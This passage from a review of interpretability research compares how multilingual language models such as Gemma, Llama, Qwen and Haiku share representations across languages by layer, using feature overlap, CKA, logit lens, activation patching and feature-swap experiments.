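Qian and Scherrer summed the probabilities of English function words at different layers as a model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Because the source text was also English, this measurement alone can't show whether the effect is the default English signal they propose or a trace of the input, but their interventions on the model pointed to the same layers.

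### Comparing the depth profiles

Shani and Basirat fitted nine clusters to token vectors from nine languages, one per language, and measured how well the clusters matched the true languages. This method does not use the output vocabulary. In both mGPT and BLOOM, the match was good in the early layers, worse in the middle and better again towards the end.

Even in the middle layers, most tokens stayed closest to their own language's cluster. In one of the two models, no other language had more than 4.8% of its tokens in the English cluster, compared with 11% if tokens were spread evenly. This is evidence against the idea that the models translate everything into English. But a vector that encodes an English-leaning concept could still fall into the French cluster if it also carries a strong marker for French, so the result doesn't rule out the weaker lean toward English that Wendler and colleagues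 propose.

| Measure | Models | Depth profile |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap (Karne) | Gemma-3-27B | Overlap between English and Russian paraphrases peaks in the lower-middle layers |
| Cosine above mismatched pairs (Wu and colleagues) | Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2, BLOOM | Largest in the middle |
| CKA (Zhou and colleagues) | Separate single-language models | Nearly flat |
| Retrieval (Kargaran and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Low at first, higher in the middle |
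| Logit lens (Wu and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B, 32 layers | English ahead of Chinese from just after layer 17 until layer 31 |
| Language clusters (Shani and Basirat) | mGPT and BLOOM, 24 layers each | Most mixed in layers 3–14 and 5–18 |

Cosine similarity, retrieval and clustering, like feature overlap, indicate that a model's middle layers are shared across languages. This result is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of feature dictionaries.

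The flat CKA curve doesn't contradict these findings. CKA subtracts each language's mean representation and is unaffected by rotation, so it can stay high while the languages' representations move apart. Each model was also trained on only one language, so nothing in its training would favor a shared region between language-specific ones.

CKA can still fall near the output in other settings. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares copies of a model, each fine-tuned to translate English into a different Indian language. At layer 36, CKA between the copies is often above 0.95 on the English source text but sometimes below 0.20 on the translations.

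The English phase found by the logit lens starts in later layers than the shared middle found by the other measures, so its start doesn't mark where sharing begins. In Llama 3.1 8B, plots of the sentence vectors already show most languages mixed together at layer 13. In the closely related Llama-3 8B, the lens detects neither language's word until after layer 17. This is probably because retrieval depends on what the model has understood of the input, while the lens can detect a word only once the vector points towards a next word.

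Different measures can give different profiles for the same models. *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) measured how much information a trained predictor could use to identify each token's language. In mGPT and BLOOM, this rose with depth, without the dip in the middle layers that the clusters showed. Part of the difference is probably that a predictor can use a language signal that barely separates the clusters. The predictor study also used 1,000 sentences in each of 21 languages, while the cluster study used 100 in each of nine.

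Basirat used the same predictor on two older models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, and found a different profile. Information about the language fell after the second layer and recovered only near the top. This difference is more likely to come from the models than from the measure. The two older models fill in missing words using the text on either side, while mGPT and BLOOM predict the next word from the preceding text only.

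Much of the early evidence for shared representations came from BERT models. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues used CKA to compare BERT models trained on separate languages, and several other groups found that multilingual BERT's early layers were language-specific and its later layers more language-neutral. These results made it plausible that newer models also have a shared region, but finding which layers it occupies requires measuring those models directly.

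## Interventions: does the model use what it shares?

Feature overlap, cosine similarity and retrieval all describe what is active inside a model. A feature can be active in two languages and still affect the output in only one of them. For instance, when a model is asked for the opposite of "small", a feature for smallness might help produce "large" in English, while in French the model produces "grand" through other features.

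To detect such differences, researchers change a feature or an activation in the running model and check whether the output responds the same way in each language. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists this as the final question to ask about a feature that seems to match across languages.

### Active features and influential features

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for each "opposite of small" prompt and pruned the features that contributed little to the answer. In all three graphs, the shared features for oppositeness and smallness lead to features that promote a word for "large", and the language-tracking features determine which language's word the model produces.

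Of the 27 multilingual features, 20 fire on all three prompts, but only 10 remain in all three pruned graphs. Half of the 20 therefore fall below the influence cutoff in at least one language.

That drop may exaggerate the difference between the languages. If each of the 20 features had a 79% chance of surviving the pruning in each graph, independently of the other graphs, about half of them would survive in all three. Also, a feature just above the cutoff in French and just below it in Chinese has nearly the same influence in both. Comparing the influence values would be more informative than counting the features that survive.

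The graphs also describe an approximation of Haiku built from transcoder features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses, which they tested by changing the features in Haiku itself.

### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

Each of the three experiments suppressed one group of features and activated another in its place:

| Swap | Where the features are | Source of the new features | Result |
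|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last token | An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | Early features at the word for "small" | An English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| One language to another | First few layers, last token | Features for the new language | The answer in the new language |

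The first two swaps are good evidence against separate representations. If the model used separate antonym features for Chinese, features from an English prompt should have little effect on Chinese text, or should push the output towards English words. Instead, Haiku gave a suitable Chinese word. However, the English features would also work if the model had converted the Chinese text into English internally.

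In the first swap, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer. The swap fails at normal strength, so these features can't be the only thing that determines the operation. The dictionary may capture only part of the signal, or other features may still support the antonym.

Activating the features at six times their normal strength also gives later layers input unlike anything they usually process. The experiment therefore shows that the Chinese computation can respond to English-derived features, but not how much it depends on them in ordinary use. Activating unrelated features at the same strength would be a useful control. When Zhou and colleagues move facts about countries between separately trained models, they include a similar control, consisting of random vectors with the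 same mean and covariance as real activations.

Two observations make it unlikely that the intervention merely disrupted the model. The output was a suitable word in the right language, which a random disturbance would seldom produce. The answer also changed at a similar intervention strength in each language. If the English features fitted the Chinese computation poorly, Chinese should have needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues saw such a difference in another experiment, in which they replaced the features for Texas in a question about state capitals. Replacement features for places that aren't US states needed a higher strength to change the answer.

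Their report that earlier features stayed unchanged during the swap adds little evidence, because the method holds fixed the activations before the intervention layer. The link from oppositeness to "large" also runs partly through attention, which the graphs can't trace. These prompts are also among the method's successes, and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

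### English as the default output

Haiku's multilingual features connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages. Its "say large" features, for example, often directly raise the probability of "large" or "big". Words in other languages depend more on an extra set of features in between, each of which promotes a particular word in a particular language.

The quotation-mark features also suggest that English is the default, because English output depends largely on suppressing the alternatives. In French or Chinese, these features activate other features for output in that language. In English, they work mostly by double inhibition, suppressing features that would otherwise make "large" less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely.

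Both findings are compatible with a common representation that connects more strongly to English words. But they come from one family of prompts, and the three swaps don't test them. A direct test would be to suppress the language features without adding new ones, then check whether French and Chinese prompts produce English answers.

### Features that recur but have little effect

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started from shared features and measured what each one does. They looked for features that help a model start translating when asked, in four settings that varied the source, target and instruction languages. One setting used no English, with Chinese instructions to translate Chinese into Japanese.

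In Gemma 2 2B, 22 features passed the selection in all four settings. By coincidence, 22 also did in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero and measured the change in COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. In each model, only one feature clearly improved translation when amplified and harmed it when removed:

| Feature | Change when doubled | Change when removed |
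|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, number 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −0.5 to −5.9 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, number 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, number 273 | −1.4 to −6.4 | −10.5 to −19.7 |

The first two features also worked in settings beyond those used to find them. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved translation in all 23 settings tested, and doubling the Gemma 3 feature did so in 22. The Gemma 2 feature had little effect on summarising or recognising names, so it doesn't boost multilingual ability in general.

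Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a feature's recurrence across languages overstates how far its causal role transfers. But most of the other 21 features in each model had weak effects even in the setting where the researchers found them. This suggests that firing often is a poor sign of influence in any language. It is weaker evidence that shared features have different roles in different languages.

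"Only one" also undercounts the useful shared features, as the table's last row shows. Removing feature 273 does severe damage in all four settings, so Gemma 3 must depend on it in each. It fails the test because doubling it also does harm, so it isn't a switch for translation. The other features might also matter in combination, since the researchers changed them one at a time.

For the two successful features, the benefit peaked at two to three times the normal activation, then levelled off or reversed. This is a reason to report results over a range of strengths, though it doesn't invalidate the sixfold activation in Haiku, where the features, model and task are different.

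### Swapping strengths between languages

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang tested shared features in bulk. They gave five models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that each model solved correctly in all six languages. This left from 60 problems for Llama to 202 for the larger Qwen.

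They trained two dictionaries for each layer, both with 128 active features per token. The ordinary one learned only to reconstruct activations. The geometry-invariant one also learned to give similar features to any two tokens from solutions to the same problem, whatever the language. The table gives the share of the 128 features that two languages have in common on the same problem. The last column counts the layers where swapping shared features disrupted the output less per feature with the geometry-invariant dictionary than with the ordinary one.

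| Model | Layers | Ordinary dictionary | Trained for sharing | Layers improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16–26 | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21–34 | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11–27 | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15–30 | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–20 | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |

Bogdanov and Huang call a layer low-sharing if less than 15% of an active set is shared, convergent if 15% to 60% is shared, and saturated above 60%. The corresponding IoU scores would be lower because these percentages are fractions of an active set.

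In the Qwen models, sharing rises towards the last layers tested instead of peaking in the middle. The texts may explain this, since each solution ends in a number and the most consistently shared features respond to the transition from reasoning to answer. Writing "29" requires fewer language-specific output features than writing "large" or "大".

The swap itself works as follows:

1. Encode the activation from the target language and the one from the donor language as features.
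2. Find the features active in both.
3. Give these features the donor's strengths and leave everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error.
4. Continue the run and measure how much the next-token probabilities change before the answer, using KL divergence, which is 0 for no change.
5. Divide the change by the number of swapped features.

A small change could mean that the features are interchangeable between languages, or merely that they barely affect the output. Two controls help to separate these explanations. A different-problem donor supplies strengths from another problem in the same donor language, which makes it the counterpart of unrelated text. The other control shuffles the donor's strengths among the shared features. For the ordinary dictionaries, the disruption per feature, multiplied by 1,000, was:

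| Model and layer | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 29 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 24 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 17 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 25 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 21 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, 15 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Using the same problem as the donor was less disruptive than using a different one in five of the seven cases, by a modest margin. If the choice of donor made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur by chance 23% of the time. With the dictionaries trained for sharing, the same problem was less disruptive in all seven cases, so the evidence that their shared features carry the content of a particular problem is stronger.

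Bogdanov and Huang also show that higher CKA doesn't guarantee that features are interchangeable. Training the models to share features raised the CKA between languages' features in nearly every layer, by up to 0.67 in Llama, but swapping features became less disruptive per feature in only 39 of the 78 layers. In Gemma, CKA rose by 0.25 to 0.41, yet the swaps became more disruptive in every layer.

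Even some of the improvements are doubtful because the measure divides total disruption by the number of swapped features. In the low-sharing layers, the new dictionaries raised the average number of swapped features from 15 to 31 and the total disruption from 0.20 to 0.30. Disruption per feature fell slightly even though the swaps changed the output more. The improvement in the convergent layers is more convincing because total disruption fell as well as disruption per feature, from 0.43 to 0.25 in total.

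### How much sharing belongs to the dictionary

Gemma fails the different-problem control, though without that control it would look like the most language-independent of the five models. Bogdanov and Huang attribute the failure to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features "regardless of problem". This figure, which they don't break down by layer, is effectively the unrelated-text baseline, and it is about as high as the overlap for the same problem.

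At layer 21, the same-problem share is 89.6%, which corresponds to an IoU of 0.81. If different problems share 90%, no excess overlap remains. If they share 87%, the corrected score is 0.18. A small excess is still possible because the different-problem figure is rounded, but correcting for it removes most of Gemma's apparent advantage over the Qwen models. Shuffling the strengths has a large effect, so they matter to Gemma's output, but strengths from another problem work about as well.

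The 90% probably depends on the dictionaries and texts as well as on Gemma. In Karne's earlier experiment on the 4B model, unrelated Serbian sentences in two scripts had an IoU of 0.25, meaning they shared about 40% of each active set. He used Google's dictionaries and short sentences, whereas Bogdanov and Huang trained much smaller dictionaries on solutions to mathematics problems, which resemble one another.

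The way Bogdanov and Huang encoded the activations may also matter. They trained their dictionaries on activations rescaled so that every entry had a comparable average and spread, but they ran the main swapping test on unscaled ones. If a few entries in Gemma's activations are always large, those entries could activate the same features for almost any text. When they repeated the test with rescaled activations, the number of shared features changed, and the comparison between the two dictionaries reversed in three of the six layers with valid results. Gemma's layer 21 produced no valid swaps, which could mean that the shared features disappeared or that the script failed. Bogdanov and Huang draw no conclusion from it.

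Changing only the dictionary's training objective also has a large effect, raising the share at layer 20 of Phi-3-mini from 16% to 39% on the same texts. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds that dictionary methods are unstable across training runs. Training several ordinary dictionaries from different random starts would show how much the share varies without a new objective.

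### A causal map by layer

Qian and Scherrer avoid most of these problems by copying whole activations. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. They compared four donors:

- **Matched:** the good run on the same sentence.
- **Shuffled:** the good run on a different sentence.
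- **Mean:** the average over all good runs.
- **Mean difference:** the average good run minus the average bad run, added to the existing activation.

The shuffled donor matches the languages but not the content, so it corresponds to the unrelated-text baseline. If all four donors produce the same effect, that effect can't depend on the particular sentence.

In Gemma-3-4B, the first effect appears at layers 15 and 16. When the good direction is into English, every donor begins to turn the output into English at these layers. At layer 16, the matched and shuffled donors each raise the output's chrF++ score, which measures character and word overlap with the English reference, by 28.5 points.

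Content follows at layer 17. In pairs with the same target language, the matched donor raises the score by 1.8 points there, while the shuffled one lowers it by 2.4. Distinctions between specific target languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk, appear around layer 24. Two other models show the same order:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
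| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over several layers. The third stage is the least certain, because few outputs switched between closely related languages. In Gemma, at most 12% did so for Nynorsk and Swedish, and at most 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. However, a logit-lens test on the model without intervention also places the distinctions between closely related languages at about layer 24.

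The English output in the first test doesn't establish that the model defaults to English, because all the donors came from runs translating into English. The better evidence is that other target languages mostly take effect later. But high-resource languages in the Latin alphabet switch about as early as English does, and Qian and Scherrer describe the default in an appendix as "English and high-resource Latin". The early stage may partly reflect which languages the model can produce easily.

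Feature counts can also miss the signal that switches the output language. At layer 16 of Gemma, the 50 highest-ranked features span only 54% of the direction that turns the output into English. When Qian and Scherrer added and removed hand-checked language features, only 0–5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76–97% when they intervened on whole activations. Lindsey and colleagues did change the output language by swapping features in Haiku, but they used a different kind of dictionary and features from the first few layers, so the two results don't directly conflict.

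### Do the causal boundaries match the overlap?

The late boundary agrees reasonably well with the overlap results. The specific target language takes effect 71–88% of the way through these models, and translation overlap drops near the output.

The earlier boundary is harder to compare. In Llama 3.1 8B, content becomes available at layer 14, and Kargaran and colleagues' plots show most languages mixed together by layer 13. But the intervention changes only the last token. If the other tokens already share their content at layer 8, copying the last token there still does little, because attention in later layers brings in content from the rest of the failing prompt. Overlap counted over all tokens could therefore rise many layers before the causal effect appears.

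With last-token pooling, the two should be closer. Qian and Scherrer's feature analysis suggests what to look for in Gemma. They separated features active in at least 90% of a pair's examples from those specific to particular sentences. The common features' share of the total falls from 0.76 at layer 16 to 0.57 at layer 17. Unrelated texts should therefore overlap less from layer 17, which is also where content begins to affect the output.

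Removing the sentence-specific features from the donor also has opposite effects at these two layers, improving the switch to English by 4.6 points at layer 16 but lowering the score by 3.6 at layer 17. The common features that raise the unrelated-text baseline therefore carry at least part of the signal for the output language. Subtracting the baseline is still right for measuring shared content, but the features it removes can affect the model's output.

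No one appears to have measured excess overlap and causal effects on the same prompts at every layer. Doing so with Qian and Scherrer's data would test whether the excess first appears at layer 17 or well before it.

### Other swaps with controls for content

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, in *Can you map it to English?*, used a stricter control for multiple-choice questions. They took 148 reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian, and copied activations from the English run into the Italian one. For the control, they copied activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct answer letter.

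Copying at layer 14, one token before the end of the prompt, corrected 68.9% of the answers. For 41.2% of the questions, only copying from the matching English question corrected the answer. For another 27.7%, the control also corrected it, so the donor may have supplied only the answer letter.

In a similar test by Qian and Scherrer, Gemma's accuracy with the matched donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while its accuracy with the shuffled donor stayed near chance. Their shuffled donor could have a different correct letter, so copying the answer may explain part of the gap. The control with the same letter rules this out. Without that control, late layers would look the most language-independent, because copying the last token at the final layer corrects almost every answer.

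Both studies use a successful run to repair a failing run on the same content. An experiment can also insert different content and check whether the output follows it. Word translation works well for this because the word and the output language can be varied separately. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) does this by patching attention heads, which move information between tokens. Patching one group of heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching another group from French–English prompts into German–Russian ones changed the output to English but kept the original meaning. Because the two prompts differ in both word and language, we can tell from the output which of these the patch transferred.

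Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division for whole sentences, in 20 translation directions. They identified heads that matter for the target language by giving the model example translations in the wrong languages, and heads that matter for meaning by replacing the examples' translations with random, unrelated sentences in the right language. Activating about 1% of each kind made Gemma-3-12B translate without instructions about as well as it does with them. Removing these heads harmed translation much more than removing random heads.

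Lasnier and colleagues describe the two groups as mostly separate because the top 5% of heads for each have an IoU of 0.13. This means the two groups share about 23% of their heads, compared with 5% by chance, so language and meaning are largely separable in these heads but not independent.
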